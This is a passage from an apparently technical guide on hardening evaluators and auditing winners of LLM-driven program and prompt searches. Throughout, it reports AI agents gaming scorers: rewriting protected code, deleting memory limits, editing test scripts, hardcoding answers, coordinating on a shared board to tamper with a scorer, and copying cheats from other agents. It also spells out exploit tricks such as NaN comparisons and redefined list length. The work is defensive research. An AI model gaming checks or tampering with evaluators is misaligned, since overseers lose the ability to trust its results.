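The formula fails when the judge is close to chance. A judge that is right on 54% of a balanced set has an FPR and FNR that sum to 0.92, so the formula divides by 0.08 and multiplies any error in the measured rate by 12.5. Correction will not produce a useful estimate from such a judge, so it needs to be replaced.

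The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the calibration set as on the answers it is scoring. A search can easily break this assumption by changing what the answers look like. The calibration answers should therefore come from the same attack and the same target model, and a new version of the judge needs a new calibration. The same applies to judges used for other tasks, such as detecting cheating in evolved code. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared the safeguards of leading models in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They checked their automated evaluator against human labels and reported its error rates separately for each subject area and model.

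### Fixing the number of tries

A success rate should also be reported with the number of tries, which should be set before the search starts and be the same for every method compared. When Nguyen and colleagues changed the budgets and search procedures of two attacks on one model, the attack that had trailed by 32 points led by 50. They recommend reporting success at several budgets, including a single try, and giving the plain request as many tries as the attack. Attacks that get the same number of answers can still use different amounts of compute, because some also need many calls to other models.

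*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests collecting several flagged answers for each request before counting it as a success. In the example with 50 tries and a false positive rate of 2%, requiring two flagged answers lowers the chance of a false success from 64% to 26% if the errors are independent. The benefit is smaller when both answers contain the same misleading feature, so people still need to read a sample of the flagged answers.

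## Hardening the evaluator before the search

While a language model reads a long text, it stores data about every token (a word or part of a word), and this cache can take up more memory than the model itself. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for programs that pick the most important part of the cache to keep, so that the model can delete the rest. Two of the winning programs were supposed to keep only 12% of the cache, and they scored 95.6 on a test of long texts, compared with 95.7 for the model with its full cache. But both programs had kept the whole cache. One line of code was meant to put the k most important tokens last and return only those, and the proposer had deleted the part that cuts off the rest. With that line repaired, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0.

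A single line in the evaluator that checked the length of the output would have prevented this. Other exploits are also cheap to prevent if someone thinks of them before the search starts. A sensible order of work is:

1. Write down what makes a solution valid, and check it in code.
2. Submit deliberately bad candidates and make sure that they fail.
3. Isolate the evaluator from the candidates, and test the isolation.
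4. Choose hidden tests.
5. Run a short pilot search, repair whatever it exploits, and start again.

### What counts as valid

Poudel and colleagues' evaluator now requires exactly k different token positions, all inside the text. It rejects any other output as invalid without measuring its quality, so a program that keeps everything can't get a high score.

The rules should cover everything the user takes for granted. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a study of program search for computer systems, gives two examples of missing rules. One task was to spread the parts of a large model, known as experts, evenly across processors. A candidate balanced the load well by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts, so the researchers added a rule that every expert needs at least one copy. Another task was to broadcast data cheaply, and a candidate cut 90% of the cost by not sending some of the data.

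The verifier should also convert the output to plain data before checking it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed eleven mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months. One of them reported a program that defined its own list type and changed the meaning of "length". In Python, measuring the length of such a list runs the candidate's code, which can return any number. Copying the items into an ordinary list and counting those avoids the problem.

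### Deliberately bad candidates

The next step is to write a dozen programs that ought to fail and run them through the evaluator. For the cache task, these could keep everything, keep nothing, or return the same token k times. Running the program that keeps everything would have revealed the missing check in one evaluation. Programs that return a constant, return their input unchanged, or crash halfway are useful tests for most tasks.

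Another good test is a program that returns "not a number", the special value that computers use for results such as 0/0. Greater-than and less-than comparisons with this value are always false. A verifier that rejects a packing if the overlap exceeds the tolerance will therefore accept this output. The safe version accepts a packing only if the overlap is within the tolerance.

The collection should also include a few good solutions, preferably unusual ones, to check that the evaluator doesn't reject them.

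A language model can suggest further attacks. The mathematicians' version of AlphaEvolve had a test stage in which a "critique agent" looked for known types of exploit in the experiment's setup. The agent identified common exploits, but new ones still appeared frequently over the 2,300 experiments, and the study has little evidence on how many exploits the agent prevented.

### Isolation

OpenEvolve uses markers to show which part of a program the proposer may edit. For a later run, Poudel and colleagues put the line that selects the tokens outside the markers to protect it. But the version they used didn't enforce the markers, and its default prompt didn't mention them. At iteration 1,073, the best program was legitimate and scored 90.7. By iteration 1,264, the best program scored 95.6, but the proposer had rewritten the protected line, and the program kept the whole cache. About ten lines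 of code would be enough to reject such edits.

The risk is greater if the proposer can rewrite whole files. In one such search, described in *Let the Barbarians In*, a program deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the resulting error and kept running without a limit. The paper recommends starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety.

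An evaluator can also restore important settings just before it scores a program. *Progress over Points* (2025) lets the proposer change any part of a program that trains a neural network. The evaluator then overrides the program's training data, validation data and error formula with its own.

Keeping the scoring code where candidates can't write to it is safer still. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), the model that improves an agent's harness can read the validation answers and scores, but it can write only to the harness and its own workspace. The scoring code runs outside the model's sandbox. *Harmony Harness* (2026) likewise argues that, for evolved harnesses, protection for the scoring files has to come from outside the code that the search can change. In early trials with fewer restrictions, some of the agents in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026)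 modified the evaluation scripts.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had shared a message board, where they coordinated attempts to fool or tamper with the scorer. It also found that the main aim of the attack seemed to be to learn how the scorer worked.

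Isolation therefore needs its own bad candidates: one that tries to read the scoring file, one that tries to change it, one that tries to open a network connection, and one that tries to leave a file for the next candidate to find. Isolation should block all four attempts. AlphaEvolve's users have to arrange this themselves because their evaluators run on their own infrastructure, as InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) explains.

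### Google Cloud's checks

For these users, Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends several checks. Each stops some exploits and misses others.

A syntax-tree check parses the program and rejects it if it contains forbidden names such as `os`, `inspect` or `exec`, which give Python code access to the operating system, access to the code that called it, or a way to run hidden instructions. The check can stop a program that looks up the expected answer in the evaluator's memory. But the forbidden list doesn't include `open`, the standard function for reading files, and numerical libraries have file-reading functions too. A list of permitted functions is safer, but neither list would have caught the programs that kept the whole cache, because they used only ordinary functions.

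A diff of the code outside the editable block against the original catches rewritten selection lines and deleted memory limits, but misses changes made at runtime. If the evaluator and the candidate share a process, one assignment inside the block can replace the clock function that the evaluator uses for timing, without changing any text outside the block.

Running the program twice on the same input and requiring identical output catches programs that sometimes pass by guessing at random. A program can still pass by fixing its random seed, or by storing its first answer and returning it on the second run. Starting a new process for each run, with no shared files, prevents it from reusing a stored answer. The check also rejects correct programs whose results differ in the last digit because parallel additions finish in a different order.

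A run time of a few microseconds suggests that the program has stored the answer instead of computing it. However, a program can hide this by wasting time, and some fast programs are legitimate, such as one that returns a stored list of 26 circles when the task is to find a good packing. In a search for faster code, a very short run time is the goal, so a better warning sign is a run time shorter than the hardware allows. Gallego scores kernels by the fraction of the hardware limit they reach, so a score above 100% would point to an exploit or a mistake in the calculated limit.

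Google Cloud also recommends putting the scoring code in a separate file that the proposer can't see. This makes it harder for the proposer to write code for particular test cases or to spot a bug in the scoring. The feedback still reveals a lot, though, because Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends returning the individual scores, penalties and error logs. Hiding the file from the proposer also doesn't stop the candidate program from reading it. Preventing that requires isolating the program from the file. The proposer needs to know the rules for a valid solution, so only the code and the test values should be secret.

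Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* suggests a score of −10,000 or −100,000 for programs that fail basic checks. Such a penalty keeps an invalid program from winning if the evaluator detects the violation and the penalty is below the worst possible valid score. AlphaEvolve maximizes its score, so a user who wants a faster program has the evaluator return the negative of the running time. If the unit is milliseconds, a valid program that takes 12 seconds scores −12,000 and loses to an invalid program at −10,000.

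### Scores with several parts

Many evaluators add several terms together, and the search may improve only the easiest one. In the task of rearranging experts, the score was the average of a load-balance term and a running-time term. ShinkaEvolve's winner rearranged the experts 13 times as fast as a strong existing program, with about the same balance. The speedup is useful, but it doesn't help someone who needed better balance. Google Cloud's remedy is to lower the weight of the dominant term, which may take two or three trial runs.

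A search may also accept a penalty because the violation gains more than it costs. Suppose that the score for faster code is

10 × speedup − w × (percentage of wrong answers)

Three invented programs would score as follows:

| Program | Speedup | Wrong answers | Score, w = 1 | Score, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 0% | 20 | 20 |
| Skips the difficult cases | 9 | 30% | 60 | 0 |
| Returns immediately | 100 | 100% | 900 | 700 |

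Tripling the weight is enough to defeat the second program but not the third, which would require a weight above 9.8. An empty program that returned twice as fast would require a weight above 19.8, so no fixed weight is safe while the speedup has no upper limit.

The shape of the penalty also matters, because a quadratic penalty still rewards small violations. Suppose that violating a constraint by an amount v adds v to the score, and the penalty is w·v². The net gain, v − w·v², is positive for every v between 0 and 1/w. With w = 1,000, the gain is largest at v = 0.0005, where it is 0.00025. That is about twice the margin by which ShinkaEvolve's packing of 26 circles beat AlphaEvolve's. A linear penalty, w·v, removes the incentive if w is greater than 1.

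Google Cloud's documentation gives conflicting advice on whether to penalize incorrect programs or reject them outright. *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends soft penalties even for hard constraints, and a score of 0.8 for a program that passes four of five tests. *Quantify the optimization target* recommends a hard gate that fails any incorrect program, no matter how fast it is, and calls this the "primary defense" against gaming.

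The two can be combined by giving partial credit in a range that no correct program can fall into. A program that passes four of five tests gets 0.8, and every correct program gets at least 1. The search can still learn from near misses, but they never beat a valid solution. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* uses a similar idea for games:

score = matches won + w × (points scored / points possible), with w < 1

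The second term can't add more than w, so one more win always counts for more than any number of points.

A hard constraint works better when any violation makes the result worthless, or when nobody can say how much a violation might raise the score. A soft constraint suits a real preference, such as lower memory use, or a search that rarely finds anything valid. One mathematician in the AlphaEvolve study wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few planes as possible, but found that the search had nothing to guide it toward a solution. The team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions. The mathematician warned that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from cutting all of them, so the final solution still needs a yes-or-no check that every edge is cut.

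Zhang and colleagues searched for programs that solve large logic puzzles, using a formula to predict each program's performance on large puzzles from its results on smaller ones. To avoid depending on a single formula, they also tried a weighted vote among 42 formulas. The original formula ranked one program second even though nobody had tested it on more than 320 variables, while the vote ranked it 172nd out of 414. Yet a search that used only the original formula found the fastest program of all, though a repeat made much less progress. The vote is therefore a useful check on a ranking, but there's little evidence that it leads to better programs.

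### Fixed seeds and fresh inputs

Google Cloud recommends fixed random seeds, which determine the test inputs the evaluator generates. With a fixed seed, every candidate gets the same inputs, and a deterministic program always gets the same score. But the search can then fit its programs to those inputs. Generating new inputs for every evaluation prevents memorization but adds noise to the scores.

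Drawing a new seed each round and scoring the incumbent and the new candidates on the same inputs gives most of the benefits of both fixed and fresh seeds. Suppose differences in input difficulty shift scores by a standard deviation of 5 points from seed to seed, and each program's own error has a standard deviation of 1 point. If two programs get different inputs, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5² + 1² + 1²), or 7.2 points. If they get the same inputs, it is √(1² + 1²), or 1.4 points. This requires one extra evaluation of the incumbent per round.

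New inputs also give bad candidates more chances to win by luck, as in Hu and Tang's prompt searches, so a search that uses them should require a clear margin before it accepts a change. The evaluator should choose the seed for these inputs in a separate process, after the proposer has written the program. Otherwise the program might be able to generate the same inputs in advance.

A fixed seed doesn't remove noise from the hardware or from a simulator with its own randomness. *Let the Barbarians In* reports that GEPA rejected 89 to 97% of proposals on a noisy network simulation, including some that seemed good. The paper recommends running each candidate several times and using the median.

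### Hidden tests

Even with fresh inputs, a program can fit whatever they have in common. Gallego's study of GPU kernels ends with six rules for designing hidden tests:

1. Check the task description for hidden values. This should include comments, examples and error messages, since the proposer may read those too.
2. Assume that a model can guess any value that comes from a short public list.
3. Don't rely on instructions that forbid gaming. The kernel with a special branch for d = 2 obeyed the wording of its instructions.
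4. Scan the code for branches that test configuration values, but don't stop there. A text search finds explicit special cases in seconds. It can't find a wrong constant, or a routine that becomes slow when the program uses it more often.
5. Measure performance on the hidden test as well as correctness. Eight of the nine fingerprinting kernels gave correct results on the hidden configuration but ran slower than the starting kernel, so a test of correctness alone would have passed them.
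6. Record why each program failed, because a failure rate alone mixes gaming with harmless cases.

The second rule matters most when choosing the hidden values. Cryptographic standards use only a few moduli, such as 3329, 12289 and 8380417, so a model can write a branch for each, which it can't do for a size drawn at random from 100,000 possibilities. The sizes also shouldn't be round numbers. In two simulations, GPT-5.5 wrote special code for grids 256, 1,024 and 2,048 wide, and the hidden tests exposed it because they used widths of 192 and 1,536.

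Gallego proves a limit on what a program can gain by naming values. If it names at most L values, the likeliest value has probability p, there are N test instances, and each special case changes the score by at most σ, then the average inflation is at most

2σL · √(p/N)

With 128 named values, a probability of 1 in 100,000, 2,048 instances and a σ of 50 points, the limit on inflation is 0.9 points. When the program could list all the values, inflation reached about 7 points in simulation with the same number of instances.

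The limit doesn't cover programs that sort values into ranges. With 25,600 equally likely values, an attack that used ranges produced almost 50 times as much inflation as one that named values. Hidden tests should therefore also change something other than a number, such as the data distribution, as in the bucket task.

### The pilot run

A short pilot shows what the search does with the finished evaluator. Before the pilot starts, it helps to write down a score that would be too high to be plausible. In the cache task, any score close to 95.7 should have stopped the run, because established methods always lost at least 25 points when they deleted 88% of the cache. In *Harmony Harness*, one variant also used an exploit to get a perfect score on 30 security tasks, on which the original harness scored 46.7.

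The mathematicians in the AlphaEvolve study usually launched a short experiment, looked at pictures of the best solutions as well as the scores, closed any loopholes and restarted. Each exploit should then go into the collection of bad candidates, so that a later change to the evaluator can't reopen the loophole.

It's best to restart with an empty archive, or at least to rescore every stored program. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one exploit with an inflated score can dominate parent selection. Its system removes suspected exploits during the run.

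A pilot run with no visible exploits is only weak evidence that the evaluator is safe. The program that rewrote the protected line took over after more than 1,200 iterations, so a 100-iteration pilot would almost certainly have missed it.

### What strictness costs

An evaluator that rejects every faulty program throws away good ideas. In *Let the Barbarians In*, one candidate program for reordering database tables hit the 600-second time limit. An automatic repair step turned it into a version that took 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run. Rejecting the candidate immediately would have prevented this, so it's worth trying to repair a failed program once before rejecting it.

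Less feedback can also slow the search. The same researchers compared three levels of feedback on a task about renting cheap cloud computers that the provider may take back at any time. The search cut costs by 7.7% when the proposer received only the total cost, by 13.0% when it also received the five worst cases, and by 10.2% when it received full details of every case. These differences could be partly luck, and Bertran and colleagues' agents did at least as well when they learned only whether they had improved. The best amount of feedback probably depends on the task, and a pilot can test this too.

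Strict rules can also exclude valid solutions that nobody expected. Poudel and colleagues' best program keeps tokens in blocks of 20, but a 12% budget for a 4,096-token text is 491 tokens, which isn't a multiple of 20. The rule that stopped the exploit, which requires programs to keep exactly k tokens, would have rejected this program, although it scored 84.6 and the best established method scored 70.6. They wrote a separate rule for programs that work in blocks, which lets the block selector determine how many tokens to keep. It would be useful to add an upper limit of one block above the budget, because that would still reject a program that keeps everything.

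## Auditing a winning candidate

A hardened evaluator can still miss exploits, and no evaluator prevents luck. Before anyone uses a winner or publishes its score, it's worth finding out where the score came from. An audit can go in this order:

1. Rerun the winner and the starting program several times on the selection set. If the gap between them shrinks, part of the gain was luck in measurement.
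2. Trace the winner's ancestors back to the starting program and score each one on held-out cases. Look for the edit after which the selection score rose and the held-out score didn't.
3. Read that edit.
4. Remove or alter the part it added, and score the result on both sets.
5. Classify the gain as real, lucky, overfitted or exploiting.

Suppose the winning prompt for the 16 messages has this ancestry (the numbers are again invented):

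| Prompt | What the edit added | Selection score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | – | 63% | 65% |
| First rewrite | A definition of "urgent" | 75% | 73% |
| Second rewrite | A rule about outages | 81% | 81% |
| Winner | "Messages about invoices are not urgent" | 94% | 79% |

The scores diverge at the last edit. A drop of 2 points on 200 held-out messages could be chance, so it helps to check only the messages that the new rule affects. If ten of the 200 mention invoices, and the second rewrite gets seven of them right while the winner gets three, the rule probably isn't worth keeping. Deleting it restores the second rewrite, but if later edits had built on the rule, deleting it would create a new prompt that would have to be scored separately.

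When the gap widens a little with every edit, the likely cause is the winner's curse from reusing the same selection set, not any single edit.

The last step needs to directly measure what the user wants, without relying on the search's evaluator. For a schedule, this could mean counting the jobs it contains.

| Rerun on the same cases | New cases, same evaluator | Direct check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
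| Gain disappears | Gain disappears | Passes | Lucky |
| Gain remains | Gain disappears | Passes | Overfitted |
| Gain remains | Gain remains | Fails | Exploiting |
| Gain remains | Gain remains | Passes | Real |

Winning candidates often combine real improvements with overfitted edits, so the verdict may differ from one edit to the next. A failure on new cases can also be harmless, as with the two GPU kernels whose starting versions left no room for improvement.

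### Scoring the ancestors

In *EvoRank*, Patel and Patel (2026) carried out most of these steps on searches for better ways to rank hotels in Expedia's results. They took the program the search had selected at each checkpoint and scored it again on 60,000 held-out queries.

The first set of searches evolved only the formula that guides the ranking model's training. Scores on the selection set rose steadily, but on held-out queries the best evolved formula beat its starting version by just 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.76). Most components of the formula changed the score by less than 0.005, which is smaller than the selection set's margin of error of 0.007 to 0.009, so the search was mostly selecting formulas that had scored well by chance.

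Removing the best formula's components one at a time, which took only five evaluations, showed that a weight that varied by query was harmful. Replacing it with a constant improved relevance, bookings and revenue.

The second set of searches could change the whole ranking program, including its input data and models. Three runs gained 0.014 to 0.018 on the selection set, and about 70% of that gain carried over to held-out queries (0.009 to 0.013).

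Scoring every ancestor of a winning program is usually practical because there are few of them. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoTrace, a dataset containing the full records of 121 searches. The searches covered six mathematical tasks and ten programming-contest problems, using four frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX). A typical search produced about 100 programs, but the median winner was only six edits away from the starting program in mathematics and four in the contests.

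For the contest problems, Pelleriti and colleagues scored the successive best programs from each search on the contest organiser's private tests. In nine of 30 combinations of framework and problem, the private result got worse although the public score had improved. Six of the nine losses were under 70 rating points, and the others were 489, 1,610 and 1,995. ShinkaEvolve lost the 1,610 points on a problem where OpenEvolve gained 1,606. A framework's good record on one problem is therefore no reason to skip the check on another.

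### Reading the edit

A language model sorted every edit in EvoTrace into nine types: changed constants, small refinements, new core algorithms, added components, speed improvements, bug fixes, deletions, reorganised code, and added or removed external libraries. Changed constants were the most common type, but the edits most likely to raise the score were rarer. The odds of a score increase were 3.58 times as high for edits involving an external library, 1.61 times as high for speed improvements and 1.55 times as high for new core algorithms.

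These odds don't measure each type's share of the total gain. Two-thirds of the edits had more than one label, so a gain often can't be credited to a single type. The figure for libraries is the least reliable because it is based on 104 edits, and libraries were the only category where the model's labels didn't match a human's well. Overall, the model and the human gave identical sets of labels to 74.5% of 200 edits.

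An auditor should look further back than the parent program. In a typical search, about 30% of added lines were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five iterations before. A suspicious line may therefore have first appeared in the lineage long before the edit at which the scores diverge.

### Changing constants and repeating prompts

EvoReplay, the software that accompanies the dataset, reruns stored programs with changes. In one experiment, a language model identified adjustable constants in 36 programs taken from the middle of searches on mathematical tasks. An optimizer then tried 24 settings for each program and left the rest of the code unchanged.

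Retuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. In 15 cases, Pelleriti and colleagues compared the retuned program with the final winner of the same search, and it matched or beat the winner in 13. One search for well-spread points finished at 0.521, and retuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886. The late gains of such a search may be valid, but they are poor evidence that it was still discovering new algorithms.

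Changing a heuristic's constants can also help detect overfitting. If a slightly different threshold removes the whole gain on the selection set but makes no difference on held-out cases, the original threshold probably suited the selection cases by chance.

EvoReplay can also repeat the prompt that produced a breakthrough. Ten repeats for each of 36 breakthroughs almost always produced working programs, but almost never the same code. The median repeat reached 76% of the original score, though the winner's curse alone would cause some shortfall. The experiment measures how much luck went into proposing the program, not whether the program is good.

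The software can also delete components, but Pelleriti and colleagues report no results from doing so. The five removals in the hotel study are better evidence that this step is useful.

### Held-out tests, judges and file checks

Reading edits takes time, so automatic detectors are attractive. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, compared three of them. They gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems, each in a folder with test cases and a test script that the agent could read and edit. They kept back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. The detectors were:

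- held-out tests, which flag a program that passes all the visible tests but fails a hidden one;
- a language-model judge, which reads the problem and the final program;
- a file check, which flags any change to the test files.

People then reviewed the flagged submissions.

Fourteen submissions from OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI passed the visible tests but failed the held-out ones. Seven used cheats, such as listing the expected answers in the code. Three used shortcuts that don't solve the general problem, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more shortcuts, all by Claude Code, passed the held-out tests too, because those tests didn't include a case where the shortcuts fail.

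Most of the file check's alerts came from Gemini deleting the test script after its correct solution had passed. Reviewers counted one of Gemini's edits to the script as cheating, but the solution it submitted in that case was also correct.

The judges did much better. On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one legitimate program but caught every known cheat, so held-out tests could add little. Two other models made no mistakes. The other nine problems had tests that were wrong or rejected valid answers, and even the reviewers found some of those cases debatable.

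The comparison is small, with only about a dozen cheats in the submissions used to test the judges. Gabor and colleagues also checked only a sample of the submissions that no detector had flagged, so they could have missed a cheat that fooled all three detectors.

The result may not carry over to the winners of a search. A list of expected answers is easy to see in a short program, but overfitted code often looks reasonable, like the GPU kernel that gave each bucket its own worker. A candidate that won by luck may have no flaw to find, and reading the code would not have exposed the problem with the first hotel searches. Held-out cases can also be far more demanding than ten more tests from the same file.

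Search winners are also harder to judge. A judge's error rate can be much higher on candidates selected by a search than on ordinary submissions, and Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on larger code bases. A judge is still useful for finding exploits, but it can't replace held-out scores as a test for luck and overfitting.

### How one exploit takes over a search

An exploit may spread through the whole archive before the final audit. Suppose a search keeps 20 programs and picks parents with probability proportional to 1/rank, as ShinkaEvolve can. If the top-ranked program contains an exploit, it becomes the parent 28% of the time. Its offspring usually keep the exploit, because removing it lowers the score. Once programs with the exploit fill the top ten places, they are chosen as parents 81% of the time.

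*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports a scorer exploit found in the logs of 600 searches. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions, but the scorer accepted schedules with only three. A program that scheduled only three scored 21,277, while the best valid programs reached about 4,400. In the worst search, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates got the score it produced.

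The exploit was the winning program in only three of the 120 searches on this task. But anyone who ran them all and kept the best program would have picked it and reported a result about five times as good as independent sampling. With the exploits removed, the advantage over independent sampling was 2%.

Oved and colleagues audited each search by going through its programs in order and rerunning one only if its logged score beat the best score that had already passed. This took about six reruns per search instead of 200. They point out that storing one number for each candidate, such as how many transactions it scheduled, would have made the reruns unnecessary.

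Rerunning a winning candidate doesn't expose every exploit. In a task about sending data cheaply between cloud regions, some programs returned a plan with false prices for the network links. The scorer used those prices to calculate the cost, so a rerun gives the same false result. Only a comparison with the original network revealed the problem.

### Barring suspects from becoming parents

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* describes Vesper, a system in which a second agent reads each program the evaluator has scored and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs flagged as exploits can't become parents.

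In the 26-circle packing task, the reviewer flagged about 8% of the programs written by GPT-5.2-Codex, and 17% when the proposing agents could also look up earlier attempts in a database. It flagged none of the programs written by the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. Without the reviewer, searches with the larger model recorded scores above 10¹⁰, although no valid packing can score above 2.72.

The check kept false records out but didn't lead to better packings. The larger model's best valid score was 2.63599 without the check. With the check, its best score was the same in one condition and 2.63110 in the other. The smaller model did worse with the check in both conditions, possibly because the reviews used up part of a fixed token budget. Each condition had only two runs, so these differences could be due to chance.

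The unchecked searches did surprisingly well given the absurd scores in their archives. They drew 30% of parents from the lower-scoring four-fifths of programs, which may have helped by preserving lineages with legitimate scores. A search that nearly always builds on its top program would be more likely to lose those lineages.

### Cheating copied between agents

An exploit can also spread because a model imitates the examples in its prompt. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one wrong test, so that only a cheat could pass. Although the instructions forbade cheating, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

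Labelling the cheat as rejected gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. This suggests that a search would do better to hide flagged programs from the proposer than to show them with a low score, although Vaid didn't test hiding them. Models also differ a lot. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

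Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small coding models until they cheated, then showed those models' code to other models as examples (*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*). Given ten examples from one of the small models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. In some chains, where each agent learned from the one before, the cheating continued after the original small model had left.

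Whether a rare cheat spreads depends on a propagation factor:

R = k · θ / u

Here k is the number of examples that each agent sees, θ is the chance that an agent cheats when exactly one of its examples is a cheat, and u is the chance that it writes a genuine solution that passes when none of them are. If a small fraction x of the examples are cheats, a fraction of about kx of the agents see one. The agents as a group then produce about kxθ new cheats for every u genuine solutions, so the fraction of cheats changes from x to about kxθ/u, which is Rx.

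With five examples and a θ of 10%, R is 0.63 for an easy task (u = 80%), so the cheat dies out, but 2.5 for a hard task (u = 20%), so it spreads. Genuine solutions limit this spread by diluting the cheats.

Neither study's percentages apply directly to a search. Vaid's agents had no honest way to pass, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted. Hu and colleagues began with models trained to cheat. A search usually offers honest ways to improve, but it also favours high scores, and neither experiment did. If an exploit's score makes it w times as likely as another program to appear among the examples, R is roughly w times as large. On the easy task above, w = 2 would raise R to 1.25, enough for the exploit to spread. Excluding flagged programs from the examples sets w to zero for every exploit the reviewer catches.

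Hu and colleagues also tested separate reviewers, which blocked most cheats but rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they knew the submission had passed the evaluator, so whoever audits a winner should probably read the code before seeing its score.

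## Holding out data and reporting the result

An audit can detect overfitting only on cases that had no part in the search, so the user has to set them aside before the search starts. Labelled examples need to be split into three sets: feedback items for the proposer to read, selection items for choosing among candidates, and *final items* (the held-out set). After the search ends, the user scores the starting prompt and the winner once on the final items.

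In their first experiments, Hu and Tang took the proposer's examples of failures from the selection set. A larger selection set gave more accurate scores and more varied examples, so they couldn't separate the two effects. Their pre-registered study used a separate feedback pool. It also used 600 new final items, because they had used the old ones to help set one of the acceptance rules.

Items with different ID numbers can still have the same text. After the study, Hu and Tang found that 12 of the 600 final questions on TREC had exact copies elsewhere in the data, and 58 of 144 runs had used at least one copy for feedback or selection. Removing all 12 changed the main results by no more than 0.2 points, but it's easier to compare the texts before splitting the data.

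A final set stays final only as long as nobody acts on its scores. If the user dislikes the result, edits the prompt and tries again, the set has become a selection set.

### How many final items

Both prompts should answer the same items. An item counts as +1 if only the winner gets it right, −1 if only the starting prompt does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these numbers is the measured gain Δ. If exactly one prompt is right on a share q of the items, each number has the variance

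v = q − Δ²

and the average over n items has a standard error of √(v/n). For a gain of Δ to equal two standard errors, the set needs

n = 4v / Δ²

With v = 0.1 and a gain of 3 points, that is 4 × 0.1 / 0.03², or about 440 items. Other cases:

| Gain | v = 0.05 | v = 0.1 | v = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 3 points | 222 | 444 | 889 |
| 5 points | 80 | 160 | 320 |

In Hu and Tang's runs, v was about 0.03 to 0.2. A search log gives a rough estimate of v in advance. For example, if only the winning prompt is right on 8 of 100 selection items and only the starting prompt is right on 3, the gain is 5 points and v is about 0.11. When the same prompt gives different answers from run to run, as happens with agents, that variation adds to v.

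These sizes are minimums. If the true gain is exactly 3 points, a test with 444 items will miss it about half the time, because the measured gain is as likely to fall below two standard errors as above. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 870 items. Scoring the two prompts on different items would raise the variance to 2 × 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.455, at accuracies near 65%, and each prompt would then need about 2,000 items instead of 444.

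### When labelled examples are scarce

Few users have 440 spare examples, so Hu and Tang tested how well smaller audit sets measure a loop's gain. They scored the starting prompt and the prompt that the loop had reached after 19 rounds, then compared the result with the gain on 300 other items. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in points:

| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | 16 selection items | 256 selection items |
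|---|---|---|---|
| Selection scores | 0 | 15.5 | 4.7 |
| Selection scores after shrinkage | 0 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| 16 unused items | 32 | 10.7 | 12.3 |
| 64 unused items | 128 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| 128 unused items | 256 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

With 16 selection items, the loop's own scores overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average. An audit on 64 unused items removed this bias and used 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the search. The remaining error of 5.7 points is sampling noise, about what the formula gives for v = 0.17. This error is almost as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points, so an audit of this size is too noisy to confirm a real gain of 3 points, though it can expose a false gain of 20.

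With 256 selection items, the loop's own scores were more accurate than the 64-item audit, because their remaining bias of 1.8 points caused less error than the audit's noise. That bias could be larger in a longer search, and the selection scores alone wouldn't show it.

If there are too few examples for all three sets, the feedback and selection sets can overlap. This makes the selection scores less trustworthy, but the final score remains unbiased.

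Each example can also serve as a final item once, in rotation. Suppose a company has 80 labelled messages. It runs five searches, each on 64 of them, and scores each winner on the 16 left out. The average of the five gains uses all 80 messages, so with v = 0.17 its standard error is roughly 4.6 points, compared with 10.3 for a single set of 16. The company then runs a sixth search on all 80 messages and deploys the winner. The average estimates the gain that the search usually achieves with 64 messages, not the gain from the deployed prompt, and it requires five extra searches.

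If no examples can be held out, shrinkage is the fallback. It nearly removed the average bias in Hu and Tang's runs, but with 16 selection items and greedy acceptance, the shrunken estimate was still up to 8.5 points too low on some tasks and up to 5.8 points too high on others.

### SIREN

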